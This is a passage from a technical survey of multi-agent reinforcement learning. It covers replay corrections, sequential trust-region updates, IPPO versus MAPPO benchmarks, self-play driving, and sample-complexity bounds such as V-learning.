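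One correction stores, with each transition, the probability that the partners would choose the actions they chose. When the learner replays the transition, it multiplies the error by an importance weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi^{-i}_{\text{now}}(a^{-i} \mid s)}{\pi^{-i}_{\text{then}}(a^{-i} \mid s)}$$

In the earlier climbing game example, agent 1's partner once chose at random and now always plays $a$. An old record in which the partner played $a$ gets a weight of $1 / \tfrac{1}{3} = 3$, and every other old record gets 0. The weighted average for agent 1's action $a$ is then 11, its true current value, however much of the buffer is old. Without the weights, agent 1 preferred $c$ once about 58% of the buffer was old.

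The drawback is that two thirds of the old records now contribute nothing. With five such partners, only one old record in 243 would count, with a weight of 243. Foerster and colleagues kept their estimates from swinging by clipping the weights to between 0.01 and 2 and taking the $(n-1)$th root for a team of $n$. This makes the weights inexact, but they would have been exact only if the agents saw the whole state. As exploration faded during training, most weights shrank towards zero, and few records contributed.

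Their other correction, the *fingerprint*, keeps every record at full weight. A Q-function that took the partners' policies as input would face a stationary problem, but a neural-network policy has far too many parameters to serve as an input. The buffer only holds records from policies the team has used during training, though, and the time of recording is nearly enough to distinguish them. Foerster and colleagues therefore added the training iteration and the current exploration rate to each observation. The network can then learn different values for unskilled early partners and skilled later ones.

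They tested both corrections in StarCraft battles of three marines against three and five against five, with one agent per marine and 2,500 training episodes. Agents with no replay buffer did worst in every case, behind even those that replayed stale data without correction. For networks that received only the current observation, importance weights helped a little and fingerprints helped a great deal. Combining the two gave no further improvement.

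Recurrent networks, which carry a memory of the episode so far, gained less from the corrections, and in the smaller battle neither correction helped them. Their memory already indicates when in training an episode was recorded. If the other marines move at random, for example, the episode must come from early in training. Foerster and colleagues checked this by fitting a linear model, which predicted the exploration rate fairly well from the network's memory alone.

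### Updating one agent at a time

Most policy-gradient methods discard their data after each update, so they have no stale buffer to correct. Their difficulty is that all the agents move at once. For a single agent, trust-region methods offer a guarantee against bad moves. They use the *advantage* $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$, so the advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. The return of a new policy $\bar\pi$ satisfies

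$$J(\bar\pi) \ge J(\pi) + L_\pi(\bar\pi) - C\, D^{\max}(\pi, \bar\pi)$$

$L_\pi(\bar\pi)$ is the expected advantage of the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visits. $D^{\max}$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities in any state, and $C$ is a constant. If $L_\pi(\bar\pi)$ exceeds the penalty $C D^{\max}$, the new policy is better than the old one.

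Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a cheaper approximation. It looks at the ratio $\rho = \bar\pi(a \mid s)/\pi(a \mid s)$ and maximises the average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\bigr)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops increasing once a good action becomes 20% more likely than before, which discourages large policy changes in a single update.

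*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a small game in which the shared reward falls even though each agent stays within its own trust region. Two agents each draw a number from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an adjustable mean, and both receive the product. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. The trust region lets each mean move by up to 1. Given its partner's current mean, agent 1 gains by raising its mean to 0.75, and agent 2 gains by lowering its mean to −0.75. Either move alone would raise the expected reward to 0.19, but the two together lower it to −0.56. If agent 1 moves first and agent 2 responds to the new mean, agent 2 raises its mean to 1.25 instead, and the expected reward becomes 0.94.

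Step size matters as much as update order here. The simultaneous update would have helped if both means had moved by less than 0.5. This is consistent with the step size used by Leonardos and colleagues, which shrinks as the team grows.

Kuba and colleagues' remedy rests on a way to split the joint advantage. Let $Q^{1:m}$ be the expected return when agents 1 to $m$ take given actions and the rest follow their policies. Agent $m$'s advantage, given what its predecessors did, is

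$$A^m(s, a^{1:m-1}, a^m) = Q^{1:m}(s, a^{1:m}) - Q^{1:m-1}(s, a^{1:m-1})$$

If we add these up over all agents, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the joint advantage:

$$A(s, a^1, \dots, a^N) = \sum_{m=1}^{N} A^m(s, a^{1:m-1}, a^m)$$

This holds in any game with a team reward. In the climbing game, the average payoff is −3.44 when both agents act at random, so the joint action $(a, a)$ has an advantage of 14.44. Agent 1's share of that advantage is −2.89, because $a$ does worse than average against a random partner. Agent 2's share, once agent 1 has played $a$, is 17.33.

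The same split turns the single-agent bound into one for a team:

$$J(\bar\pi) \ge J(\pi) + \sum_{m=1}^{N} \Bigl[ L^m(\bar\pi^{1:m-1}, \bar\pi^m) - C\, D^{\max}(\pi^m, \bar\pi^m) \Bigr]$$

$L^m$ is agent $m$'s expected advantage when its predecessors already act by their *new* policies. An agent can make its bracket zero by keeping its old policy, so maximising the bracket never gives a negative value. The sum of the brackets therefore can't be negative, and the team's return can't fall. Agents that update simultaneously compute their gains against their partners' old policies, and the sum of those gains doesn't bound the joint result.

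The algorithm collects a batch of episodes, estimates the joint advantages, draws a random order and lets each agent in turn maximise its bracketed term. Two practical versions are HATRPO, which limits the divergence directly, and HAPPO, which uses PPO's clip. Kuba and colleagues proved that, with exact advantages, the return never decreases and every limit point is a Nash equilibrium. In the climbing game, $(b, b)$ is a Nash equilibrium with a return of 7, so a team can stop there without violating the guarantee.

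The agents update in sequence but do not collect fresh episodes in between. A later agent learns from episodes in which its predecessors followed their old policies, and it corrects for this by multiplying the advantage by

$$\prod_{k=1}^{m-1} \frac{\bar\pi^k(a^k \mid s)}{\pi^k(a^k \mid s)}$$

This is the same importance weight used with the replay buffer, and it also becomes highly variable in a large team. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, 2026) studies a voting game in which every agent earns 1 if at least half of them choose action 1, and −1 otherwise. All the agents learn to favour the same action, so their ratios compound. For the 17th agent to update, the product averages 1 over the recorded actions, but by the paper's formula its average square is at least 328.

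They also measured the effect in HAPPO, using simulated robots in which each agent controls part of the body. The variance of the advantage estimate could grow exponentially with an agent's place in the update order, and it reached a million in a humanoid with 17 agents. The random order spreads the noise among the agents without reducing it. Le and Ta limit how much earlier updates can inflate the estimate, and in most environments this version beat the baselines they tested. Other methods avoid the product by letting each agent's policy depend on its predecessors' actions, but then the agents cannot act separately.

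In Kuba and colleagues' own experiments, every method won all its games on three StarCraft maps, so those maps don't show which method is better. On the simulated robots, HATRPO and HAPPO beat PPO both with and without a central critic, and the margin widened as the number of agents grew. However, the PPO baselines used one network for all body parts, while HATRPO and HAPPO gave each part its own, so some of the margin may come from the separate networks.

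### One network for the whole team

Parameter sharing reduces the number of distinct policies to one. The partners still change, but they change in step with the learner.

Sharing one policy can also force agents to behave alike. Kuba and colleagues describe a game in which $n$ agents choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 only if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other. Separate policies solve this easily. If all agents share a policy that picks 1 with probability $p$, they succeed with probability $2p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2}$. The best choice is $p = 1/2$, which gives $2/2^n$, or one success in 512 attempts on average for ten agents.

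This result assumes that the shared policy cannot tell the agents apart. Papoudakis and colleagues add each agent's number to the network's input, which in principle removes the obstacle because the network can then assign one action to agents 1 to 5 and the other to agents 6 to 10. But a single network must still fit every role, and they cite earlier evidence that this can become a bottleneck when the agents differ a lot.

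On average, sharing network parameters raised returns in every environment tested except the matrix games. The averages were too noisy for a firm conclusion, but the improvement looked significant for several pairs of algorithm and task, and it tended to be larger where rewards were rarer. On the parcel line, one successful episode gives a shared network ten examples of a rewarded pass, while ten separate networks get one each. Every robot there should do the same thing, so sharing has no drawback.

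### Independent PPO against central critics

The simplest way to test whether a central critic helps is to run the same algorithm with and without one. Independent PPO (IPPO) gives each agent a critic that receives only that agent's observation, while MAPPO gives the critic information about the whole state. In Yu and colleagues' version of MAPPO, the critic takes no actions as input and estimates only the value of the state. Lowe and colleagues' stationarity argument therefore does not apply to it, because the value of a state still shifts whenever any agent's policy does. Yu and colleagues instead justify the extra information as a way to learn values more accurately and so reduce the noise in the policy updates.

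"Independent" is also used loosely here. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), each agent has its own networks and its own reward. The studies below mostly train one shared network on the whole team's experience, which is a form of centralised training.

Most of these studies use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit with a limited field of view and the game's built-in program controls the opposing army. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found that IPPO matched or beat methods with centralised value functions on several hard maps. Yu and colleagues then tuned both versions of PPO across all the maps, and Papoudakis and colleagues included them in their wider comparison.

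| Task and measure | IPPO | MAPPO | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 6 units against 24, % won | 80 | 0 | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues |
| same map | 98.4 | 100 | Yu and colleagues |
| StarCraft, 6 against 8, % won | 60 | 9 | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues |
| same map | 84.4 | 88.3 | Yu and colleagues |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30, % won | 69.5 | 93.8 | Yu and colleagues |
| Hanabi, 2 players, average score | 24.00 | 23.89 | Yu and colleagues |
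| Hanabi, 5 players, average score | 20.75 | 23.04 | Yu and colleagues |
| "Tiny" warehouse, 2 robots, return | 20.2 | 21.2 | Papoudakis and colleagues |
| "Tiny" warehouse, 4 robots, return | 31.8 | 49.4 | Papoudakis and colleagues |

The first two rows describe the same map. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues took their MAPPO figures from another paper's implementation, but their own version with a central critic also did much worse than IPPO on hard maps. A year later, a better-tuned MAPPO won every game there. On these maps, the implementation mattered far more than the critic's input.

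The central critic performs better when there are many agents or when they lack important information. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own, and IPPO fell behind as the number of players rose from two to five. In the warehouse, robots earn a reward only when they deliver a requested shelf, and each sees only a 3-by-3 patch of floor. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute the central critic's advantage there to the narrow passages, which four robots can block but two rarely do.

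In the warehouse, where rewards are rare, both versions of PPO learned, while independent Q-learning, MADDPG and value decomposition, which splits a team's Q-function among its members, earned almost nothing. PPO could train for up to 40 million steps, against 4 million for the methods that reuse stored experience, so part of the gap may reflect the extra training.

### How much coordination the tests require

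Equal scores on a test are weak evidence about non-stationarity if a policy can pass the test without reacting to other agents. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies on the StarCraft maps with only the time step and the agent's number as input. These policies could only follow a fixed script, but on several maps they did as well as policies with full observations, because each battle starts with the same units in the same places.

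The scripts failed on four maps, but IPPO and MAPPO won similar shares of games on each of them. In Yu and colleagues' results, IPPO won 98% of games and MAPPO won 100% with 6 units against 24. Their respective win rates were 84% and 88% with 6 against 8, 83% and 84% with 8 against 9, and 88% and 89% with 5 against 6. Memorised battles therefore cannot fully explain the near-tie between the two methods.

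SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues' replacement, randomizes the units and their starting positions in every battle. Scripts failed on every map. After 10 million training steps, IPPO and MAPPO still performed almost identically, and both won few games when outnumbered 23 to 20. A harder variant hides each enemy from all agents except the first to spot it, so the team has to pool information indirectly. MAPPO and QMIX, a value-decomposition method, struggled on this variant. A central critic ought to matter most on this kind of task, but Ellis and colleagues did not compare MAPPO with IPPO on this variant.

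An algorithm's ranking in StarCraft is a poor guide to its performance on other cooperative tasks. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran eleven algorithms, including MAPPO, HAPPO and QMIX, on tasks with no opposing team, such as kitchens where two cooks must share the work, and mazes of locked rooms. Many methods that lead in StarCraft did worse than standard baselines on these tasks. The benchmark did not include independent PPO, so it does not settle how much a central critic helps.

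Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, tested smaller games with off-the-shelf settings. Independent Q-learning was one of the two best players of Pong, where both sides see everything. In a task where each of two agents knows only the other's destination, it matched the centralised methods only with a recurrent network. In a game where three predators hunt a faster prey, independent agents learned to play well individually but not to cooperate with allies.

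### Why independent PPO kept up

Small policy steps have the best direct evidence. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that removing PPO's clipping made performance collapse on all six maps they tried. Lowering the learning rate without clipping did not restore performance, so clipping does more than slow learning. They suggest that it suppresses occasional disastrous updates that would disrupt the other agents' learning.

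Yu and colleagues also found that setting the clipping parameter $\epsilon$ to 0.2 or above often led to worse final policies, while 0.05 made learning slower but steadier. Reusing each batch for 15 passes worsened results on hard maps, where 5 or 10 passes worked well. This may be because small changes in each agent's policy multiply across the team. If ten agents each make their chosen action 20% likelier, the joint action becomes $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$ times as likely. At 5% each, the factor is only 1.6.

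However, these experiments never held the partners fixed, and clipping also helps a single agent in an ordinary environment. To show that clipping works by limiting non-stationarity, researchers would have to train one agent among frozen partners and find that clipping helps less there.

Large batches also mattered. Training on the whole batch at once gave the best result on 22 of 23 StarCraft maps, while splitting it into four parts failed on every map Yu and colleagues selected for that test. Final performance was poor below a certain batch size. More data per update averages out the randomness of the partners' choices but can't remove drift, as the two-robot example with 1,000 recorded episodes showed.

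Shared networks probably contribute too, especially when rewards are rare, but they cannot explain why two versions of PPO perform equally well when both use them.

The tests leave out the hardest kind of coordination. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO is prone to relative overgeneralisation in a stag hunt that penalises agents for hunting alone. In Papoudakis and colleagues' runs of the repeated climbing game, IPPO and MAPPO both scored exactly 175, the total reward for playing $(b, b)$ every time. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that a StarCraft battle breaks a difficult simultaneous choice into a sequence of easier ones. An agent can join an attack that is already under way, whereas the climbing game pays 11 only if both agents switch at the same time.

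### Self-play at scale

In *self-play*, an agent trains among copies of itself, which is an extreme form of parameter sharing. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) applied it to driving, using a simulator called Gigaflow. According to *SHRED* (2026), a single policy controlled the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and it learned without human demonstrations. Extra inputs to the shared network made road users behave differently from one another, which avoids the uniform behaviour that parameter sharing can cause.

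*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that Gigaflow is one of a generation of simulators that run more than several hundred thousand steps per second. Even at 100,000 steps per second, the 10 million steps of a StarCraft run would take under two minutes. The paper also reports that driving performance improved in proportion to the amount of self-play experience.

The other drivers' behaviour keeps changing in this scheme. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this drift as a benefit because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, so the interactions get harder without anyone having to design them. Gigaflow also randomised the simulated world, and the resulting policies coped with conditions that differed from training, although all the maps were synthetic and all road users moved by the same physical model. *SPACeR* (2025) cites Gigaflow as a demonstration that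 large-scale self-play can produce robust driving.

Driving is easier than the parcel line in one respect, since each road user has its own goal and need not wait for a team reward to learn whether it succeeded. Self-play driving results are nonetheless hard to reproduce at a smaller scale. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu with methods based on Gigaflow's. They negotiated intersections without collisions in purpose-built scenarios but fell short of Gigaflow on two standard benchmarks. They also exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

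Training among copies would encourage that last habit, because every other driver on the road follows the same policy. *SPACeR* identifies the resulting divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to real-world use, and counters it by rewarding the policy for driving as a separate model of human drivers would.

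## Why the joint policy space grows exponentially

The methods above make the learning problem more stationary but no smaller. Each extra agent adds only a few inputs to MADDPG's critic, but it multiplies the number of joint actions those inputs can encode.

### Counting actions, states and policies

If agent $i$ has $A_i$ actions, the team has $A_1 \times A_2 \times \dots \times A_N$ joint actions, while the separate action sets add up to only $A_1 + A_2 + \dots + A_N$. Suppose every agent is a robot with five actions and ten possible positions:

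| Agents | Joint actions | Separate actions, added up | Joint states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 50 | $10^{10}$ |
| 100 | about $8 \times 10^{69}$ | 500 | $10^{100}$ |

A joint Q-table needs an entry for every pair of joint state and joint action, which for ten robots is about $10^{17}$ entries.

A deterministic joint policy gives each agent one action in every state, so $N$ agents with five actions each and $S$ joint states have $5^{NS}$ joint policies. Two robots with ten possible positions each have $S = 10^2 = 100$ joint states and about $6 \times 10^{139}$ joint policies. For ten such robots, $S = 10^{10}$ and the number of joint policies has about 70 billion digits. If each robot's action depends only on its own position, ten robots still have $5^{100}$ joint policies, or about $8 \times 10^{69}$.

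Planning can be fast even when the number of policies is huge. A single agent with 100 states and five actions has $5^{100}$ policies, but planning algorithms for Markov decision processes find the best one quickly because they work back from the end of the task and choose the best action for each state. The computation grows with the size of the table of states and actions. A team can plan the same way if every agent sees the whole state, but its table has a column for every joint action. If the agents see different things, planning state by state no longer works.

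### Planning when agents see different things

An agent with private observations bases each action on its whole observation history. With two possible observations per step, a ten-step task has 2,046 histories, and an agent with five actions has $5^{2046}$ deterministic policies. A twenty-step task has about two million histories. A lone agent can compress its history into a probability for each state and plan with those probabilities. An agent in a team also has to allow for what its partners may have observed, because their actions depend on those observations.

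Bernstein and colleagues proved their hardness result for Dec-POMDPs by turning a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle gives a square board, some types of tile, the pairs of types that may sit next to each other, and the type that must go in the upper left corner. The question is whether a valid tiling of the whole board exists. In the two-agent version:

1. The environment picks two squares at random, one binary digit at a time, and shows one square to each agent.
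2. Each agent names a tile for its own square without knowing the other's.
3. The team earns 0 if the two answers could belong to one valid tiling, and −1 otherwise. If the squares are the same, for example, the tiles must match.

The agents can guarantee a reward of 0 only if they agree on a complete valid tiling in advance. On a board of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the task takes about 40 steps, but the agreement has to cover more than a million squares. A single controller that saw both squares would only need to choose two tiles that fit that pair.

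A single agent that sees only part of the state has an easier problem than a team does. The single-agent problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Exact algorithms solve it in exponential time, while the team problem probably needs doubly exponential time. The results for single agents and teams both assume fewer steps than states. Bernstein and colleagues note that if the task never ends, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

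In the worst case, finding a nearly optimal joint policy for a team is no easier than finding an optimal one, but this doesn't imply that any particular task is hard. The parcel line also has private observations, and its best joint policy is obvious. The hardness result doesn't depend on team size, since it already holds for two agents. Large teams also need a lot of data, which is a separate difficulty that remains even when every agent sees everything.

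### The price of trying every joint action

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the most direct way to learn a Markov game. The learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state, joint action and step. It samples every combination equally often, builds an estimated game from the results and computes an equilibrium of that game. With $S$ states, $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples that suffices is of order

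$$\frac{S H^4 \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the most that any agent could still gain by deviating. Like the other bounds below, this one leaves out constants and logarithms. There are $SH\prod_i A_i$ combinations to sample, and each needs about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples. For ten agents with five actions each, ten states, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 1$, the total is about a trillion. For 100 agents it is about $10^{75}$.

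This growth is called the *curse of multiagency*. It affects any method that estimates a separate value for every joint action, including joint Q-learning. A neural network may need less data if it generalises well to joint actions it hasn't seen, but these bounds don't cover that case.

### V-learning, step by step

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) removes the product of the action-set sizes from the sample-complexity bound by never estimating the value of a joint action. Its agents learn by playing episodes of $H$ steps, without a simulator.

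For every state $s$ and step $h$, each agent keeps an estimate $V_h(s)$ of its future return, a count of visits and a policy over its own actions. The estimate starts at $H + 1 - h$, the largest return still possible, and the policy starts uniform. Each agent also runs a separate *adversarial bandit* algorithm for every state and step, which repeatedly chooses among a few actions and receives only the loss of the action it chose. Its regret stays small for any sequence of losses, even one picked by an opponent.

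When the game reaches state $s$ at step $h$, each agent does the following:

1. It draws an action from its policy for $(s, h)$ and observes its own reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It adds one to its visit count, which is now $t$, and sets the learning rate to $\alpha_t = (H+1)/(H+t)$.
3. It updates its running estimate, $\tilde V_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha_t)\,\tilde V_{\text{old}} + \alpha_t\,\bigl(r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\bigr)$.
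4. It sets $V_h(s)$ to the running estimate or to $H + 1 - h$, whichever is smaller.
5. It gives the bandit algorithm for $(s, h)$ the action and its loss, $(H - r - V_{h+1}(s'))/H$, and gets back a new policy.

The learning rate gives more weight to recent visits. With $H = 10$, the hundredth visit gets a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.01 in a plain average. The bonus $\beta_t$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$, so rarely visited states look better than they probably are and the agents go back to them.

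V-learning is a form of independent learning because no step uses another agent's actions or rewards. An independent Q-learner favours the action with the best estimated value, and that estimate becomes outdated when its partners change their behaviour. V-learning instead chooses actions with a bandit algorithm, whose guarantee still holds because it does not assume that an action's average payoff is fixed.

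V-learning's guarantee is consistent with the earlier lower bound, which showed that no learner can keep its regret small over a whole Markov game against an arbitrary opponent. V-learning's bandits control regret separately at each state and step, the theorem assumes that all agents run the algorithm, and the guarantee applies to a policy that the agents assemble afterwards.

That output policy replays past play. Before an episode begins, the agents receive one shared random seed, which they use as follows:

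1. They draw one of the training episodes at random.
2. At each step, they look up the visits to the current state at that step before the drawn episode, and draw one of those visits, with recent ones more likely. Each agent then acts by the policy it had at that visit.
3. The episode of that visit replaces the drawn episode, and they repeat the lookup at the next step.

Because the agents share the seed, they all draw the same visits without further communication. The replay draws visits with the same weights used to compute $V_h(s)$, which is a weighted average over past visits, each of which used the next step's values at the time of that visit.

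### Why the largest single action set is enough

A game with one state and one step shows why this works. Let $\pi_t$ be the agents' policies in round $t$ and $u^i$ agent $i$'s expected payoff. Agent $i$'s bandit has low regret if, for every fixed action $a$,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u^i(a, \pi_t^{-i}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u^i(\pi_t) \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose the agents draw one past round together and replay it. The first average is agent $i$'s expected payoff if it always plays $a$ while the others replay the round, and the second is its expected payoff if it replays the round too. So no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by opting out before the round is drawn.

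A joint policy, which may use a shared random signal, is an $\varepsilon$-approximate *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no agent can raise its expected return by more than $\varepsilon$ by committing to a different policy before seeing the signal. A Nash equilibrium meets this condition and also requires the agents to randomise independently.

A bandit algorithm with $A$ actions needs about $A/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to bring its average regret down to $\varepsilon$. Every round of play is a round for all the agents' bandits at once, so the agent with the most actions determines how long the team must play. In the full game, the bound is of order

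$$\frac{S H^5 \max_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. The number of agents enters only through a logarithm. With five actions each, ten states, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 1$, this comes to about five million episodes, for ten agents or for 100. The best earlier bound for learning without a simulator was about $10^{13}$ episodes for ten agents.

According to Jin and colleagues, any algorithm needs at least order $S H^3 \max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so V-learning's dependence on the sizes of the action sets can't be improved, though its dependence on $H$ might be. With a simulator, an algorithm called Q-FTRL needs about $S H^4 \sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ sampled transitions. This grows more slowly with $H$ than V-learning's total, since each V-learning episode has $H$ transitions, but it depends on the sum of the action set sizes rather than the maximum. Chen and colleagues conjecture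 that one algorithm could have both advantages.

### What a coarse correlated equilibrium is worth to a team

A coarse correlated equilibrium can be a poor result for partners. Suppose that in the climbing game, a shared signal tells both agents to play $a$ in 5% of rounds and $c$ in the other 95%. The team earns $0.05 \times 11 + 0.95 \times 5 = 5.3$ on average. If agent 1 instead committed to $b$ in advance, it would earn 6 in 95% of rounds and −30 in the other 5%, an average of 4.2. Committing to $a$ would earn 0.55 on average, and committing to $c$ would earn 4.75. Agent 2 can't gain by committing to one action either, so this is an exact coarse correlated equilibrium, although it earns less than half the maximum of 11 and less than the 7 from $(b, b)$.

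It also depends on agents not using the signal to find a better action. When the signal assigns $c$ to agent 1, agent 1 could infer that agent 2 will also play $c$ and switch to $b$, earning the team 6 instead of 5. A *correlated equilibrium* must also withstand such deviations. V-learning can find one with a different bandit algorithm, but the bound then grows with the square of the size of the largest action set.

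Nash equilibria are much harder to learn in general. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) cites earlier proofs that the number of samples needed for an approximate Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players in the worst case. This holds even in one-step games where each player has two actions and every sample shows the exact payoffs. Computing a Nash equilibrium is also hard, even when the players know the whole game. The difficulty disappears for two players with opposed rewards, where V-learning finds a Nash equilibrium within its usual bound.

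It also disappears for teams, because a game with a team reward is a potential game. Song and colleagues give an algorithm for potential games that reduces the problem to single-agent learning and needs about

$$\frac{\Phi_{\max} S H^3 \sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^3}$$

episodes, where $\Phi_{\max}$ bounds the potential. For a team, that is at most $H$. This is a large improvement on the $1/\varepsilon^6$ of Leonardos and colleagues. But the Nash equilibrium it finds may still be $(b, b)$ in the climbing game, or the one in which every robot on the parcel line keeps the parcel.

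### Large state spaces and unreliable simulators

V-learning depends on returning to the same states. If every state is new, each bandit gets one round and learns nothing. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) and a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues replaced V-learning's tables with function approximation. In both, each agent approximates its own Q-function, which depends only on the state and its own action, by a weighted sum of $d$ features. Earlier theory had approximated joint Q-functions, so the number of samples needed still grew exponentially with the number of agents.

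Both rely on *policy replay*, which stores old policies instead of the old transitions in a standard replay buffer, since those go stale as partners change. In every iteration, the agents run a mixture of the policies learned so far to collect fresh data from the states those policies reach. They then work from the last step to the first, computing an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium at each step and using its values to compute the equilibrium at the step before. The resulting policies depend only on the current state and step, unlike those produced by V-learning's replay.

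The bound in Cui and colleagues grows as the fourth power of both the number of agents and $1/\varepsilon$. The bound in Wang and colleagues grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$, the best possible rate, but depends on the number of actions. Both assume that the function class can represent the values the algorithm computes from one step to the next, although Cui and colleagues also have results for a class that fits them only approximately. According to Wang and colleagues, the game would be essentially tabular again if the class had to represent such values for every possible policy.

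In *robust* games, each agent allows for an inaccurate simulator by judging a joint policy by its worst-case return over all transition probabilities within a distance $\rho$ of the simulated ones. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, November 2026) explains why averaging over partners' actions, which is harmless in an ordinary game, gives the wrong answer here. For example, a partner might choose at random between two actions, one leading to a state worth 0 and the other to a state worth 1, where the worst case can shift half of the probability. The worst-case values of the two actions are then 0 and 0.5, which average to 0.25. An agent that first averages over its partner's actions sees a 50–50 chance of each state, and the worst case moves all of the probability to the state worth 0, so the agent computes a value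 of 0 instead of 0.25.

For the same reason, a single sampled next state can't give an unbiased estimate of a worst-case value. Wang therefore draws a batch of next states for each joint action the agents play, and all agents learn from the same batch. The sample bound is of order $S H^5 D^4 \max_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$, where $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and $1/\rho$. The earlier bound for this model was $S H^3 D \prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$.

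Whether the new bound is smaller depends on the number of agents and on $\varepsilon$. For ten agents with five actions each, $H = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, it is about 20 times smaller at $\varepsilon = 1$ but about five times larger at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With twelve agents, it is smaller at both values of $\varepsilon$.

Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, use linear functions to handle very large state spaces, and their algorithm's regret also grows with the size of the largest action set. They avoid the averaging problem by defining the worst case around transition probabilities that already average over the other agents.

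| Method | What it finds | Data | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling every joint action | Nash or coarse correlated | Simulator samples | $S H^4 \prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Q-FTRL | Coarse correlated | Simulator samples | $S H^4 \sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
| V-learning | Coarse correlated | Episodes | $S H^5 \max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
| V-learning, other bandit | Correlated | Episodes | $S H^5 \max_i A_i^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
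| Reduction to single-agent learning | Nash, in potential games | Episodes | $\Phi_{\max} S H^3 \sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^3$ |
| Policy replay, with tables | Coarse correlated, current state only | Episodes | $S^2 H^6 \max_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Shared batches | Robust coarse correlated | Simulator samples | $S H^5 D^4 \max_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ |

### States, networks and the best joint policy

Every bound in the table contains $S$, the number of joint states. Ten robots with ten positions each give $10^{10}$ joint states, so V-learning's bound at $\varepsilon = 1$ rises from five million episodes to about $5 \times 10^{15}$. These algorithms remove the exponential growth that comes from actions but not the growth that comes from states. Linear function approximation replaces $S$ with the number of features, but this requires finding a small set of features that works. Other methods shrink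 the state by truncating each agent's Q-function to its neighbourhood or by replacing the other agents with a population average.

V-learning also assumes that every agent sees the whole state. Its guarantees therefore don't apply to agents that act on private observations, so they are consistent with the hardness of Dec-POMDPs.

The 2023 bounds above apply to weighted sums of features, not to deep networks. Cui and colleagues were motivated by the success of independent PPO, which they found surprising because each agent's own Q-function ignores changes in its partners' policies. Their theorems show that learning from such functions can succeed in principle. However, the algorithms they analyse are quite different from PPO, so its success in experiments is still largely unexplained.

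None of these results guarantees the best joint policy for a team, and in the worst case none could without exponentially many samples. Suppose ten agents each enter one of five digits, and the team receives a reward of 1 if the whole combination is correct and 0 otherwise, however many digits are right. A team that never repeats a guess needs about 4.9 million attempts on average. Any combination with at least two wrong digits is a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can fix it alone, so a team that stops there meets every guarantee above with a return of 0. A faster search needs a reward with more structure, such as one that value decomposition can split into a score per agent, so that the choice that maximizes each agent's own score is also part of the best joint action.

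## Localised policies: ignoring distant agents

The amount of data V-learning needs still grows with the number of joint states. In many large systems, however, each agent directly affects only a few others, and V-learning's bound does not use this structure. For example, a traffic signal changes the queue at the next junction within a minute, but affects the queue across town much later, if at all. Methods for networked systems use this structure so that the size of each agent's estimates depends on its neighbourhood, however many agents lie beyond it.

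### Agents on a graph

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, place the $N$ agents on a graph. Each agent $i$ has its own local state $s^i$, and its next state depends only on its own action and on the current states of its neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_i$, which is the agent itself plus the agents linked to it:

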